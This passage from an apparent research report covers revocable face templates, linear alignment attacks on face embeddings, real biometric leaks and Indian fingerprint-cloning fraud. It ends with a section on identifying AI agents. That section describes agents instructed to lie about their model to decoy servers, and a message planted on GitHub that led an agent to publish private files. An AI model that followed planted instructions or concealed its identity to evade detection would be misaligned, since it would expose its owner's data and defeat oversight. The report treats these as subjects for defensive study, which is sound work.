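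They then compared templates of the same person from different copies, as happens when a thief submits an old template after the service has moved the victim to a new copy. They tested all 45 pairs of copies on photos of white and African American women, groups on which matchers tend to be less accurate. For the first ResNet copy, the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 was a similarity of 0.38, and even the highest score between copies was below it. Same-person scores between copies were typically lower than scores between strangers within one copy, so in this test a revoked template would typically match the victim's new template less closely than a stranger's would.

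The service can move one victim to a new copy without affecting other customers. It has to keep a list of who is on which copy, and it needs a photo to re-enrol the victim, either from its archive or a new one from the customer. Training a copy took between 10 and 18 hours on four graphics cards. Bhatta and colleagues describe the number of possible copies as unlimited, though they tested ten and list the maximum as an open question.

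Bowyer sits on the advisory board of FaceTec, a company that sells face verification and liveness software. The paper discloses this in a footnote, which adds that the results do not necessarily relate to FaceTec's products. Such a company gains if customers believe that faces are replaceable, and also if they accept the paper's other conclusion, that revocable templates still need strong liveness checks. The code is public, so others can check the comparison between copies without relying on the researchers' word, but the comparisons the researchers chose not to make matter more.

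### The same map, turned around

Matchers like these compare templates by the angle between them. Rotating every template in the same way leaves those angles unchanged, so the matcher would work exactly as before. Training therefore does not favour any particular orientation, and two copies of a matcher trained from different random starting values can end up with the same arrangement of faces, rotated differently.

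Suppose templates have just two numbers, and one network turns the enrolment photo into (0.8, 0.6) and the next day's photo into (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity, the sum of the products, is 0.96. A second network produces the same templates rotated by 90 degrees, (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so their similarity is also 0.96. If a thief submits the first network's enrolment template to a system that uses the second, the system compares it with the second network's template of the next day's photo and gets −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28, which looks like a stranger's score. Rotating the stolen template by the same 90 degrees restores the 0.96.

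*Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) found that real networks behave much like this. The researchers took ten public face recognition networks with different designs, training photos and training objectives, and estimated linear maps between them. Each map is a fixed matrix that rotates and stretches one network's templates to fit another's. They tested the maps on IJB-C, a demanding collection of photos and video frames, at a false match rate of 1%. The networks accepted 96% of genuine pairs on average when each used its own templates, and 95% when one network's mapped templates were compared with another's. Maps that could only rotate reached 91%.

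The results were weaker at stricter thresholds, and some pairs of networks mapped poorly onto each other. To estimate a map, the researchers needed templates that both networks had made from the same pictures. A few hundred pairs of templates were often enough, and nobody needed to know who was in the pictures.

McNeely-White and colleagues also tried a practical case. Two participants in a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, had each processed the same images and given them shared random labels to keep the sources anonymous. The researchers matched faces across the two resulting sets of templates without seeing any of the images or having access to either network. They did not try to impersonate anybody, and they recommended strong encryption for stored templates.

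### Aligning networks in 2026

Rubab and colleagues challenged the claim that separately trained networks give revocable templates. They studied four face recognition networks and ten general-purpose image models, such as CLIP and DINOv2. For each pair, they learned a linear map using data from 70% of the people in a dataset and tested it on the other 30%.

The most striking result concerns ArcFace and another recognition network, AdaFace. On CFP, which has ten frontal photos each of 500 people, searching one network's gallery with the other's templates found the right person first 0.57% of the time, about as often as guessing would. After alignment, it did so 98.53% of the time. In one-to-one verification at an FMR of 1%, alignment raised the share of true matches from 1.2% to 68.4%. The share after alignment was 96.7% on LFW and 89.4% on WebFace, another collection of internet photos. A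 map learned on CFP also worked on LFW, where 99% of searches succeeded, so the thief's sample need not closely resemble the victims' photos.

The 98.53% figure probably overstates the threat. Under the paper's definition of the search, the gallery seems to include the second network's template of the same photo the search starts from, and finding the same photo again is easier than recognising the person in another one. The figure better fits a service that computes new templates from archived photos, a case Bhatta and colleagues allow, than one that asks customers for a new selfie.

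The gap between 98.53% and 68.4% also comes from the difference between the two tasks. A search succeeds if the right person scores higher than the other 149 people in the test set, even if all the scores are low. Verification, the check that protects an account, succeeds only if the score passes a fixed threshold. For most pairs of general-purpose models, fewer than 15% of true matches passed the threshold at an FMR of 0.1%.

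Rubab and colleagues conclude that templates from separately trained networks are "transferable rather than revocable". They also cite a 2026 journal article in which Bhatta, King, Bowyer and another co-author again report incompatible copies.

The two groups' results are compatible because they ran different tests. Bhatta and colleagues compared templates as they came out of the network, without alignment. Rubab and colleagues aligned templates but used different networks rather than retrained copies of one. They also used an FMR of 1%, a hundred times looser than Bhatta and colleagues' 1 in 10,000, and their method needs pictures that both networks have processed.

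Retrained copies should, if anything, be easier to align than ArcFace and AdaFace. McNeely-White and colleagues point out that training networks to sort photos under the same labels pushes them toward similar templates, and the copies in the revocation study had identical photos and labels. Two of the ten networks in *Canonical Face Embeddings* come closest to a direct test. They had the same design and training photos and differed mainly in how many identities each training step considered, and the paper calls them highly compatible. This is only one pair, trained by somebody else for another purpose, so it strongly suggests but does not establish that retrained copies can be aligned.

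The need for paired pictures is the best defence of the revocation scheme. If the networks run only on the service's own servers and nobody outside receives a template, a thief with one stolen database has nothing to pair it with. But if the networks run in an app on customers' phones, or if the thief breaks in again after the reissue and gets both sets of templates under the same account numbers, the thief can easily get pairs. Switching copies would then at most delay the thief.

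For bare templates, the argument over alignment matters less than either side suggests. A thief who can rebuild the face from a stolen template doesn't need to align anything, because the new network turns the picture into a valid template. The faces rebuilt in *LBFTI* passed a different network 94% of the time on LFW. Switching networks protects better against a thief who can feed templates to the comparator but can't get a picture past the injection and liveness checks.

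### A shared test

One experiment could settle most of this. An independent evaluator would take retrained copies of a network, like those Bhatta and colleagues made, and simulate an attack by a well-informed thief after a reissue. The thief would have the victim's old template, the old token if the scheme uses one, and a set of pictures that both the old and the new copy had processed. The evaluator would align the old template with the new copy as well as they could, then report how often it gets into the victim's new account at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

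The number of pictures should range from none to several thousand, since services differ in how much they expose. With no pictures, the result should match the finding of Bhatta and colleagues. If the thief's success rate stays near a stranger's even with thousands of pictures, their claim holds for any thief a service is likely to face. If it reaches that of genuine users after a few hundred, switching copies of the network is no better than keeping the old one, at least where the network is easy to access.

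The evaluator should re-enrol people from both archived and new photos. They should also rebuild the face from the old template and submit it, because a scheme that resists alignment but accepts the rebuilt face offers very little protection. They could run the same test on token-based schemes such as BioHashing and PolyProtect, measuring unlinkability before and after alignment.

At the reported training times, ten copies would take only about a week on four graphics cards, and the code for both the copies and the alignment is already public.

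## What has followed when biometric data leaked

Laboratory tests show what a thief could do with a stolen template or photo, but evidence of what thieves have done comes from breach notices, police cases and fraud statistics. Public accounts of six leaks between 2015 and 2026 contain no documented case of anybody using a leaked face, voice or print to pass as its owner. Criminals in India have emptied bank accounts with copied fingerprints, but they mostly took the prints from public land records rather than a hacked database.

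### What New York told its patients

NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public health system in the United States, told patients and staff in its March 24 *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had entered its systems around November 25, 2025 and copied files. Staff noticed suspicious activity on February 2, but the intruder kept access until February 11. By the time the notice appeared, the intruder could have held the earliest files for four months. The organisation reported at least 1.8 million affected people to the federal health department, according to Biometric Update's *Data breach exposes medical, financial, biometric data of 1.8 million* (2026).

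The files may have held almost all the information a hospital has about a person, including fingerprints and palm prints. The notice advised people on what to do about most of it.

| What may have leaked | Can the owner replace it? | Advice or help in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Yes | Change it, and any similar password elsewhere |
| Card and bank account numbers | Yes | Check statements and report fraud |
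| Social Security numbers | With difficulty | Credit monitoring, a fraud alert or a freeze on the credit file |
| Diagnoses and test results | No | Check insurers' statements for treatment the patient never had |
| Fingerprints and palm prints | No | None |

NYC Health + Hospitals also reset the credentials of every compromised account. Its main offer to individuals was 24 months of free identity protection from a company called Kroll, open to anyone who had been an employee or patient of the hospital system since 2020. According to a longer version of the notice, the service includes alerts when a customer's file at one credit bureau changes, unlimited advice from a fraud specialist, and an investigator for people whose identity is stolen. To get the credit alerts, a customer must be over 18 and have a Social Security number, a US address and an existing credit record. These requirements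 exclude children and probably some of the uninsured patients the system exists to serve.

Credit monitoring detects new loans, so it would not detect someone using a copied fingerprint to open a door at the victim's workplace. The monitoring also ends after two years, while a 30-year-old patient may use the same fingerprints for another fifty.

The hospitals could have given useful advice about the prints if they had disclosed whose prints they held, whether the files were images or templates, and which system used them. Biometric Update noted that nobody outside knew whether the prints belonged to staff, job applicants or patients. *NYCHHC says hackers stole medical data and fingerprints during breach* adds that the organisation gave no reason for storing them, and that job applicants there generally give fingerprints. If the prints came from background checks, the intruder probably has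 full images, and there may be no template to reissue. If they came from a door lock or a time clock, the hospitals could delete the old records and let staff switch to another finger or a card.

Paubox's *LeakNet claims 12 million affected in NYC hospital breach* advises patients to treat any login that relies on a leaked print as compromised, and to add another authentication factor wherever a service allows it. For most people, this applies more to a reader at work or at a gym that compares prints on a central server than to the lock on their own phone.

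In June 2026 Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, sent the hospitals' chief executive seven questions about security protocols, dates, notification and further reporting (Senate HELP Committee, 2026). He did not ask what people should do once somebody else has their fingerprints.

The number of victims may also grow. A data extortion group called LeakNet posted a preview of files on July 27 and claimed to hold records on more than 12 million people, according to SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026). The hospitals have not confirmed that figure, and screenshots cannot prove it.

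### Five other leaks

The New York response is typical. The table lists it with the others. In the last column, "none reported" means only that the published accounts mention no case.

| Leak | What it exposed | People | What victims got | Misuse of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Fingerprint records | 5.6 million | Free identity theft and fraud protection | None reported |
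| BioStar 2, 2019 | Fingerprints and face recognition data | More than 1 million | No remedy announced when the news broke | None reported |
| NYC Health + Hospitals, 2025–26 | Fingerprints and palm prints | At least 1.8 million in the whole breach | 24 months of identity protection | None reported |
| Mercor, 2026 | Interview video, face data and identity documents, according to lawsuits | Not published | Direct contact from the company | None reported |
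| ClarityCheck, 2026 | 9,042,977 images, many of faces | Unknown | The company closed the database | None reported |
| IDScan, 2026 | Scans of driver's licences and other documents | 13 to 15 million, by the company's estimate | Free credit monitoring and identity protection | None reported, though the scans were on sale |

The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, lost its background investigation files on people who apply for security clearances. It first counted 1.1 million people whose fingerprints had been stolen. *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million after the agency found archived records that nobody had analysed. Federal experts considered the ability to misuse the prints "limited" at the time, but Schumach acknowledged that this could change as technology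 developed. The agency set up a working group with the FBI and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to study possible misuse, and promised to inform the victims if new methods appeared. That promise is the only remedy in the six cases designed for a trait that lasts a lifetime, but it depends on the government learning of new methods and still having the victims' addresses.

Suprema, a South Korean company, runs BioStar 2, which controls doors at more than 1.5 million locations, including banks and police forces. In 2019 the researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found its database open to the public, with the biometric data unencrypted, as Tripwire describes. They also found administrators' passwords in plain text, which let them change records and add users. At first, the passwords were the worse problem, because an intruder who could add users could enrol their own finger instead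 of copying someone else's. Suprema could fix that by changing the passwords and checking the user list, but this would not undo the exposure of more than a million people's fingerprints and facial data. Suprema's head of marketing said the company would evaluate the findings before deciding whether to make an announcement.

Mercor recruits people to produce training data for AI companies and uses an AI interviewer to interview them on video. Its breach in March 2026 began with a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source software package. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* summarises the law firm's complaint on behalf of the victims, which alleges that thieves took about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. These remain allegations, and Hausfeld is seeking more clients for the case. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* counted at least seven class actions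 by late April, and Mercor strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims. If the complaint is right, the stolen files are unusually complete, because one applicant's folder could hold an identity document, video of their face and a recording of their voice.

ClarityCheck, a reverse-lookup service, helps customers find out who is behind a phone number or photo. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reports that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found its image store open on the internet. The company closed it quickly and thanked Fowler. Customers seem to have uploaded the pictures themselves to check up on other people, so many of the faces, including some children's, probably belong to people who have never heard of ClarityCheck. The company may have no way to reach them, a difficulty the other leaks don't have.

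IDScan checks identity documents for bars, car rental firms, gun shops and banks. Its breach became public in September 2026 because the journalist Brian Krebs found a dark web marketplace selling access to 153 million driver's licence scans, and confirmed the records were real by looking up his own. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the company's notice instructed search engines not to list it. IDScan later put the number of affected people at 13 to 15 million and said the intruders had access from April 1 to September 2, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026).

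A driver's licence holder can get a new card, perhaps with a new number, but the new photo will show the same face. IDScan's notice lists names, birth dates and document numbers among the stolen data but does not mention the portraits. An impostor would need the portrait for a selfie check, and the stolen scan links it to a name and document.

### Where criminals have used copied fingerprints

India has the best-documented fraud using copied biometrics. Aadhaar, the national identity system, gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and other biometrics. Under the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS), a customer can withdraw cash from an agent in a village shop by giving the number and placing a finger on a scanner. Banks built it for people without a card, a smartphone or a nearby branch. It requires no second factor, so a thief can take the money with a copied fingerprint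 and the customer's Aadhaar number, which many offices have on file.

Scroll's *Stolen fingerprints, empty bank accounts* reports that the YouTuber Pushpendra Singh went to a bank branch in Haryana and learned that his mother's account, which had recently received the proceeds of a land sale, was empty. The branch manager said that criminals could copy fingerprints from property documents. Indian land deeds often carry the parties' fingerprints and Aadhaar numbers, and several states had put the deeds online.

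Police in different Indian states have traced copied fingerprints to online land records. In Cyberabad they arrested a gang whose leader had downloaded the names, Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints of more than 10,000 people from Andhra Pradesh's land registration portal. They seized 2,500 copied fingerprints and 340,000 rupees in cash, then about $4,360, according to Biometric Update's *Gang spoofing fingerprint biometrics busted by India's Cyberabad police*. In Bengaluru they arrested seven people for more than 120 similar crimes, also using prints from online land records, according to Biometric Update's *India continues its fight against Aadhaar fraud*.

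India's Ministry of Finance gave the same source in *Cyber Fraud* (2024), passing on the central bank's view that AePS fraud most often begins with an Aadhaar number and fingerprints taken from elsewhere, "mainly land / property registration records". The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, told Parliament that nobody had reported any cloning of Aadhaar data. UIDAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the police cases support its statement for fingerprints. The statement is less certain for Aadhaar numbers. The digital security researcher Srikanth Lakshmanan told Scroll that criminals trade Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints separately, so a leaked list may have supplied the numbers used in some of these thefts.

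Criminals can also collect biometrics directly from people, without a leak or a public record. More recently, in October 2026, Delhi police arrested two men in Mathura who allegedly ran fake health camps to collect villagers' Aadhaar details and biometrics. The police link the data to more than 3,000 activated e-SIMs and to frauds worth 26.4 million rupees, according to Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026). British criminals similarly use bogus "lifestyle survey" calls to record voices.

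### How large the Indian fraud is

Nobody can say exactly how much fraud has followed biometric leaks. India's Ministry of Finance told Parliament in *Aadhaar-enabled Payment System* (2023) that the central bank's ombudsman received 293 complaints about the system (AePS) between mid-November 2021 and March 2022, about 64 a month, and 1,829 in the following 12 months, about 152 a month. By July 2024, citizens had reported around 29,000 AePS frauds to the national cybercrime portal, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024).

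The 29,000 include frauds that didn't involve a copied fingerprint. Some agents hand over less cash than they record, and others may trick a customer into pressing the scanner twice. When asked directly about cases of biometric cloning, the Home Ministry replied that the National Crime Records Bureau keeps no separate figures on them. The total also looks small beside the 200 million transactions the government counted in a single month. But many victims are poor and don't check their balance often, and some never learn that money is missing.

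Banks' own reports are also hard to interpret. TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) reproduces a government answer in which Aadhaar-related frauds rose from 366 in the financial year 2024–25 to 3,319 in 2025–26, while losses rose from 3.2 million to 21.9 million rupees. The average loss was under 9,000 rupees in both years. The central bank changed its rules in July 2024, partway through the first of those years, and banks now report only cases they conclude were frauds on the bank. The figures therefore leave out cases banks classed as frauds on the customer, and part of the rise may come from banks learning to use a new category.

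### What the authorities did about it

The Indian authorities tried to make a copied finger less useful. None of them tried to replace the compromised templates, and doing so would not have stopped criminals who had copies of the fingers themselves.

- UIDAI lets people lock their biometrics, so that the system refuses every fingerprint, genuine or not.
- It built software that checks whether a fingerprint comes from a live finger, and advised banks to use it.
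- Banks had to offer customers a way to switch AePS withdrawals off, and were advised to disable the service for some kinds of account.
- A monthly cap of 50,000 rupees limits withdrawals and certain payments.
- The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre asked states to mask the fingerprints on deeds they publish.

Locking is the closest thing to revocation that any of the victims in this section received. It stops a fingerprint from being used to authenticate, much as freezing a card stops it from being used to pay. Lakshmanan objects that many people need their fingerprints to work. A family that collects food rations with a fingerprint would lose the rations, and government employees who clock in with Aadhaar could not record their attendance. He proposed a lock on the bank account instead, so that people could protect their money and keep using their fingerprints for everything else. The switch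 that the government listed in 2024 does roughly that, for customers who know about it.

The liveness check took longer to arrive than official announcements suggested. UIDAI promised it for March 2023, and the Finance Ministry said that July that it was already in place. But early the next year, after a series of incidents had shown it was missing, Biometric Update's *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud* still described it as a commitment. The scanners may explain some of this. One security consultant told Scroll that the devices in UIDAI's own centres require a live finger, while those of private operators are less sensitive. Claims from customers disputing withdrawals fell, according to Biometric Update's *India pushes liveness detection to biometric devices to cut payments fraud*, but this happened before the software was fully in place,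 so the software can't have been the only cause.

Extra safeguards also shut out honest customers. Biometric Update's *Indian PM warned of rising Aadhaar payment fraud* reports that 10% to 15% of transactions failed when large banks began to require a linked mobile number. An unnamed banker said that many of these customers do not own a phone. NIST's rule that a physical authenticator must accompany any biometric would have stopped most of the thefts, but it would also have locked out the people India designed the system for.

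The central bank has since issued new rules on vetting the agents who run the payment machines. They took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Saraf and Partners' *RBI Publishes Directions for Due Diligence of Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025). Goa's former police chief, Muktesh Chander, told Scroll that a fake finger works only if the person running the machine is careless or an accomplice.

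### Is the harm rare, or late?

People who think the danger is small can point to almost no reported misuse of the fingerprints stolen from the Office of Personnel Management eleven years ago. Scientific American's *What Could Criminals Do with 5.6 Million Fingerprint Files?* explained at the time why misuse would be difficult. A thief would have to decrypt the files, work out the format, rebuild the print and make a physical copy, and might then face a second safeguard. The stolen data also included addresses and birth dates, which are far easier to exploit. Kayvan Alikhani of the security firm RSA thought the theft was mainly a psychological blow.

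In *Stealing Fingerprints*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that nobody knows what stolen fingerprints will be worth, because nobody knows what fingerprints will unlock. If people were using them at cash machines in twenty years, he wrote, the stolen files would become very profitable.

Alikhani and Schneier disagree about what the thieves have. Alikhani inferred from the agency's reassuring tone that it had encrypted the files. Schneier wrote that it had stored copies of actual fingerprints, in which case the thieves would have no template to reverse and most of the obstacles Alikhani described would disappear. The agency's statement doesn't settle the question.

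India's experience counts against the argument that the difficulty of copying a fingerprint protects victims. The Cyberabad gang's leader had been a desktop publishing operator, and the gang started from scanned paper documents. They succeeded because one system paid out cash to anyone who supplied a number and a matching fingerprint, which is more or less the cash machine that Schneier imagined. The shortage of places where a copied print is worth money has therefore probably protected American victims more than the difficulty of copying one. That protection lasts only as long as banks and employers don't add such places, which victims can't control.

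Somebody may also have used the 2015 prints without prompting any complaint. Schneier and others suspected the Chinese state of the theft. An intelligence service has little interest in bank accounts, but it could compare the prints with those taken at a border and recognise an American official travelling under another name. It would not need a fake finger or a faulty scanner to do this. The official might never find out, and a government that did find out would have good reasons to keep quiet.

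Recognition may matter more than impersonation in the IDScan case as well. The security researcher Zach Edwards told Whittaker that the breach is especially damaging because it links names, addresses and photos. A stalker with these records and ordinary face recognition software could find a stranger's home address from a snapshot. None of the three approaches to recovery prevents this. A liveness check or a passkey stops somebody from logging in as the victim, but not from finding where the victim lives.

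The evidence suggests that leaked biometric data has rarely led to fraud so far. Criminals who have used copied traits collected them from public documents or from the victims themselves, and seem not to have needed a breached database. The public record on espionage and stalking is too thin to show how often leaks have led to either.

### What an incident report cannot show

When an organisation says it has found no misuse, it usually means only that its own search found none. TechRadar noted that, without a deeper investigation by ClarityCheck, nobody could confirm how long the images were exposed or whether they had been copied. No collection appeared on the dark web under the company's name, but a thief who keeps the files for private use has no reason to advertise them.

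The counts are also uncertain. The government's first figure for stolen fingerprints was a fifth of its second. IDScan's estimate of 14 million people is about a tenth of the 153 million licence scans on sale. The estimate could be too low, or repeat visits could explain the gap, since about 11 scans each is plausible for people who often go to bars. IDScan did not say how it reached its estimate or whether it has the logs to check it, and it has not seen the full set of stolen files.

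Most importantly, the records do not connect a fraud with the leak that made it possible. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 1.8 million New York victims suffers fraud with a copied fingerprint over the next decade. Those 180 cases would be spread across ten years and perhaps dozens of banks, employers and police forces. Each victim has also left fingerprints on door handles, and may have given them to a former employer or a visa office, so no single investigator would have reason to suspect the hospital.

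Better fraud records would fix much of this at modest cost. Whenever a bank or police force concludes that a criminal used a copied trait, it could record which trait, whether the criminal presented a physical copy or injected a file, and where the copy came from: a breach, a public document, deception of the victim, an insider, or unknown. Many entries would read "unknown" at first. The Indian police cases show that the source is sometimes easy to identify, because the gang still has the downloaded documents when officers arrive.

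Statisticians could then compare people in a leak with similar people outside it. If print or face fraud normally affects 20 people per million each year, a group of 1.8 million should have 36 cases a year. If the New York victims had 100, the leak would be the likely cause of most of the extra 64, though nobody could tell which cases it had caused. The comparison would have to run longer than the 24 months of monitoring to test the claim that the harm comes late.

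India could run a version of this with data it may already have. States were told to mask the fingerprints on their online deeds, and they probably did so at different times. If AePS fraud fell first in the states that masked first, land records were the main source, as the central bank believes. If fraud continued after masking, either criminals had already downloaded the fingerprints they needed, or the fingerprints are coming from a source nobody has named.

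## Should AI agents be recognised by behaviour or by issued keys?

The Indian thefts depended on what one payment system accepted as proof of identity. Shops, banks and software companies now have to decide what to accept as proof from AI agents that act for people. A service can try to recognise an agent by its behaviour, or it can require a key that an issuer gave the agent and can cancel.

Few AI agents have a key of their own today. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work for anyone who holds them. The rest let agents use human employees' logins.

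### What an agent's actions give away

The case for behaviour is that a service can observe it even when an agent has no key, doesn't identify itself or lies about what it is. An agent's actions depend on its AI model and on its harness, the program that gives the model tools and instructions and carries out its commands. Four studies from 2026 tried to identify the model, the harness or both from the outside.

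Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models look up answers on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, all through the same harness, which showed them only screenshots. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the pauses between them, and the researchers trained a classifier to identify the model from these records. They evaluated the classifier by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a model's sessions or attributes another model's sessions to it.

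The headline figure of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia tasks. Averaged over all the models and task sets, the score was 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The classifier scored 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

The pauses between actions were the most useful clue, so the researchers added random delays. A classifier trained on ordinary sessions became much less accurate, but one retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents clicked. Instructing the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure had a similar effect. In a shopping test, it lowered the classifier's score from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining raised the score to 0.955.

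Changing the harness, the program the model runs in, lowered the score more. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another, though training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. So the classifier had learned how a model behaves in a particular harness.

In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues focused on the harness, the program that runs the model. They built a website with five small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse passes over its panel. The site recorded request timing, network connection details, and the visitor's mouse and keyboard use. Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so they differed only in their harnesses. Claude's and Gemini's agents configured their network traffic almost identically but moved the mouse and pressed keys differently.

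With all of this information, a simple classifier separated the six agents, human visitors and traditional web crawlers without error. After only three requests, its F1 score was a little over 60%. The perfect result comes from one website designed to bring out differences, so an ordinary shop should expect lower accuracy. Some of the network clues are quirks that a developer could remove in the next release.

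### Agents that lie about their model

Attackers have the most reason to hide which model they use. In *Say Shibboleth* (November 2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built decoy servers that appeared to hold valuable credentials. To get them, an attacking agent had to name its model and write short texts, such as a notice to a control room. The researchers identified the model by the first believable name the agent gave or, if it gave none, by comparing its wording with samples from known models.

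On the two decoys that collected text, this method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. Most of that accuracy came from agents giving their names, which alone identified the model in 84% to 90% of runs. Wording alone identified it in only 36% to 54%, depending on the decoy and on whether the classifier had been trained on that harness and kind of attack.

The researchers then instructed agents running on six of the models to give a false name. The accuracy of identifying agents by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy by wording fell only from 81% to 77%. This test of wording was easier than the main one because it used a single task and the database already covered every model, harness and task.

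Pasquini and colleagues suggest believing a declared name only if the database holds writing samples for that model. This raised overall accuracy on agents that gave false names from 8% to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models outside the database. An agent that gave the name of a model in the database would pass the filter, so a defender would do better to check whether the agent's wording matches that model's samples.

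They identified harnesses by other signs, such as how long each one waits for a slow reply and whether it hides parts of a password before the model reads it. With their rules, they picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026), another study from November, gave agents multiple-choice questions with no right answer in place of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and GPT-5.6-Luna always chose blue.

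The method turns such counts into probabilities, adding one to each count so that no answer has a probability of zero. With seven colours to choose from, the estimated probability of red is 21/27 for DeepSeek and 1/27 for GPT. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, an answer of "red" makes DeepSeek 21 times as likely as GPT. A second question that separates them equally well raises this to 441 times, if the answers are independent. Qwen-3.7-Flash also always chose red, so other questions are needed to tell it apart from DeepSeek.

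With ten questions, the method identified the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials. In tests with four real agent programs and seven models, its accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. Accuracy again depended on the agent program. In OpenClaw, which warns its model that outside content is untrusted, the method recognised Claude Sonnet 5 from ten answers only 67.1% of the time.

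Yan and colleagues also asked the 25 models directly what they were, and only 8% of the replies were exactly right. Most agents in the honeypot study did name themselves correctly, probably because an agent can often find its model's name in the settings of its harness, whereas Yan and colleagues asked bare models. A declared name may therefore be only as reliable as those settings.

### The signal belongs to everyone who uses the model

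None of these four studies tried to tell apart two agents with the same model and harness, which a shop would need to do to recognise a customer. If two companies run the same software, a method that recognises the software will confuse their agents nearly every time, giving a false match rate close to 100%. Biometric matchers have the same trouble with identical twins, but millions of agents may share the same popular software.

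An owner could switch to another model, but there are few to choose from. Yan and colleagues tested 25 models and four agent programs, which make 100 combinations, so an agent's combination is about as easy to guess as a two-digit PIN. In practice it is easier, because many people choose the popular ones.

An agent's behaviour can also change when its model is upgraded. Yan and colleagues treat every updated model as a new one and collect fresh answers from it, at a cost of roughly $4.50 to $17. That is cheap for a website that only wants to know which model is visiting, but it doesn't help a shop recognise a returning customer whose agent may behave differently after an upgrade. Some upgrades change little, and with ten questions the method mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6% of trials. But it separated most versions of the OpenAI, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models almost perfectly. The better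 a method separates versions, the more often a shop using it will fail to recognise a regular customer after an upgrade.

Nobody can revoke a behavioural pattern either. A service that blocks a stolen pattern also blocks everyone else who runs the same software, and an attacker can rent that software too. Owners may prefer that their agents not be recognisable, since a website that knows an agent's model can choose attacks that work on that model, as Lugoloobi and colleagues warn.

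Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as an identity signal because the same instructions can lead an agent to act differently each time. The fingerprinting studies show that models can still be recognised, because their behaviour has consistent patterns despite the random variation. The conclusion does hold for individual agents, but because agents that share software behave too much alike.

### Issuing, limiting and replacing an agent's key

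A key avoids these problems because two agents with identical software can hold different keys. The passkeys people use do not suit agents, since a person has to approve each login. *Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) proposes a version for agents in which a separate program, called the authenticator, holds the keys and the model never has access to them.

1. To issue a key, the authenticator creates a key pair for one service inside the computer's secure hardware. It sends the service the public key with an attestation of how well the hardware protects the private one.
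2. To limit the key's scope, the agent's owner signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to do something, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. As with a passkey, the signature covers the service's address, and here the harness supplies that address, not the model.
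4. Keys rotate by expiring. An agent in the cloud gets a new key for each task, and one on a laptop keeps its key until the mandate expires or somebody cancels it.
5. To revoke a key, the service stops accepting it and the authenticator destroys the private half. The owner can then sign a new mandate for a new key.

The proposal responds to real thefts. In the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. They could not have copied a key that cannot leave its hardware. In another case, a message planted on the code-sharing site GitHub led an agent to read private files and publish them. The agent had access to those files because its token covered everything its owner could reach. A mandate limited to one project would have contained the damage.

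These are predictions, since nobody has built the full system. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan also concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, and that people may approve requests without reading them. The design assumes that the attacker does not have administrator access to the computer.

Agents also pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to establish whose authority they are using. Otsuka and colleagues describe "on-behalf-of" tokens, proposed by the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, which name both the user and the agent so that the service can record that the agent placed the order and for whom. This works for one handover, but if the agent passes the task to a second agent and that one to a third, no standard in production use lets each service trace the permission back to the person. The guiding rule is that every handover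 may narrow the permission but never widen it, and Otsuka and colleagues find that services have no common vocabulary for checking this.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent is allowed to make it. They argue that services should check permission at every action rather than once at login. An agent with a valid key can still follow instructions that somebody planted in a web page.

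### When to cancel a key

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan lists several reasons to cancel an agent's key, including an expired mandate, an administrator's decision, a failed repeat of the hardware attestation, and a gap in the signed log of the agent's actions. A key can also become unsafe in ways these checks would miss. The table combines that proposal with methods Otsuka and colleagues describe, and adds what the owner would have to repair before issuing another key.

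| Event | What could reveal it | Repair before a new key |
|---|---|---|
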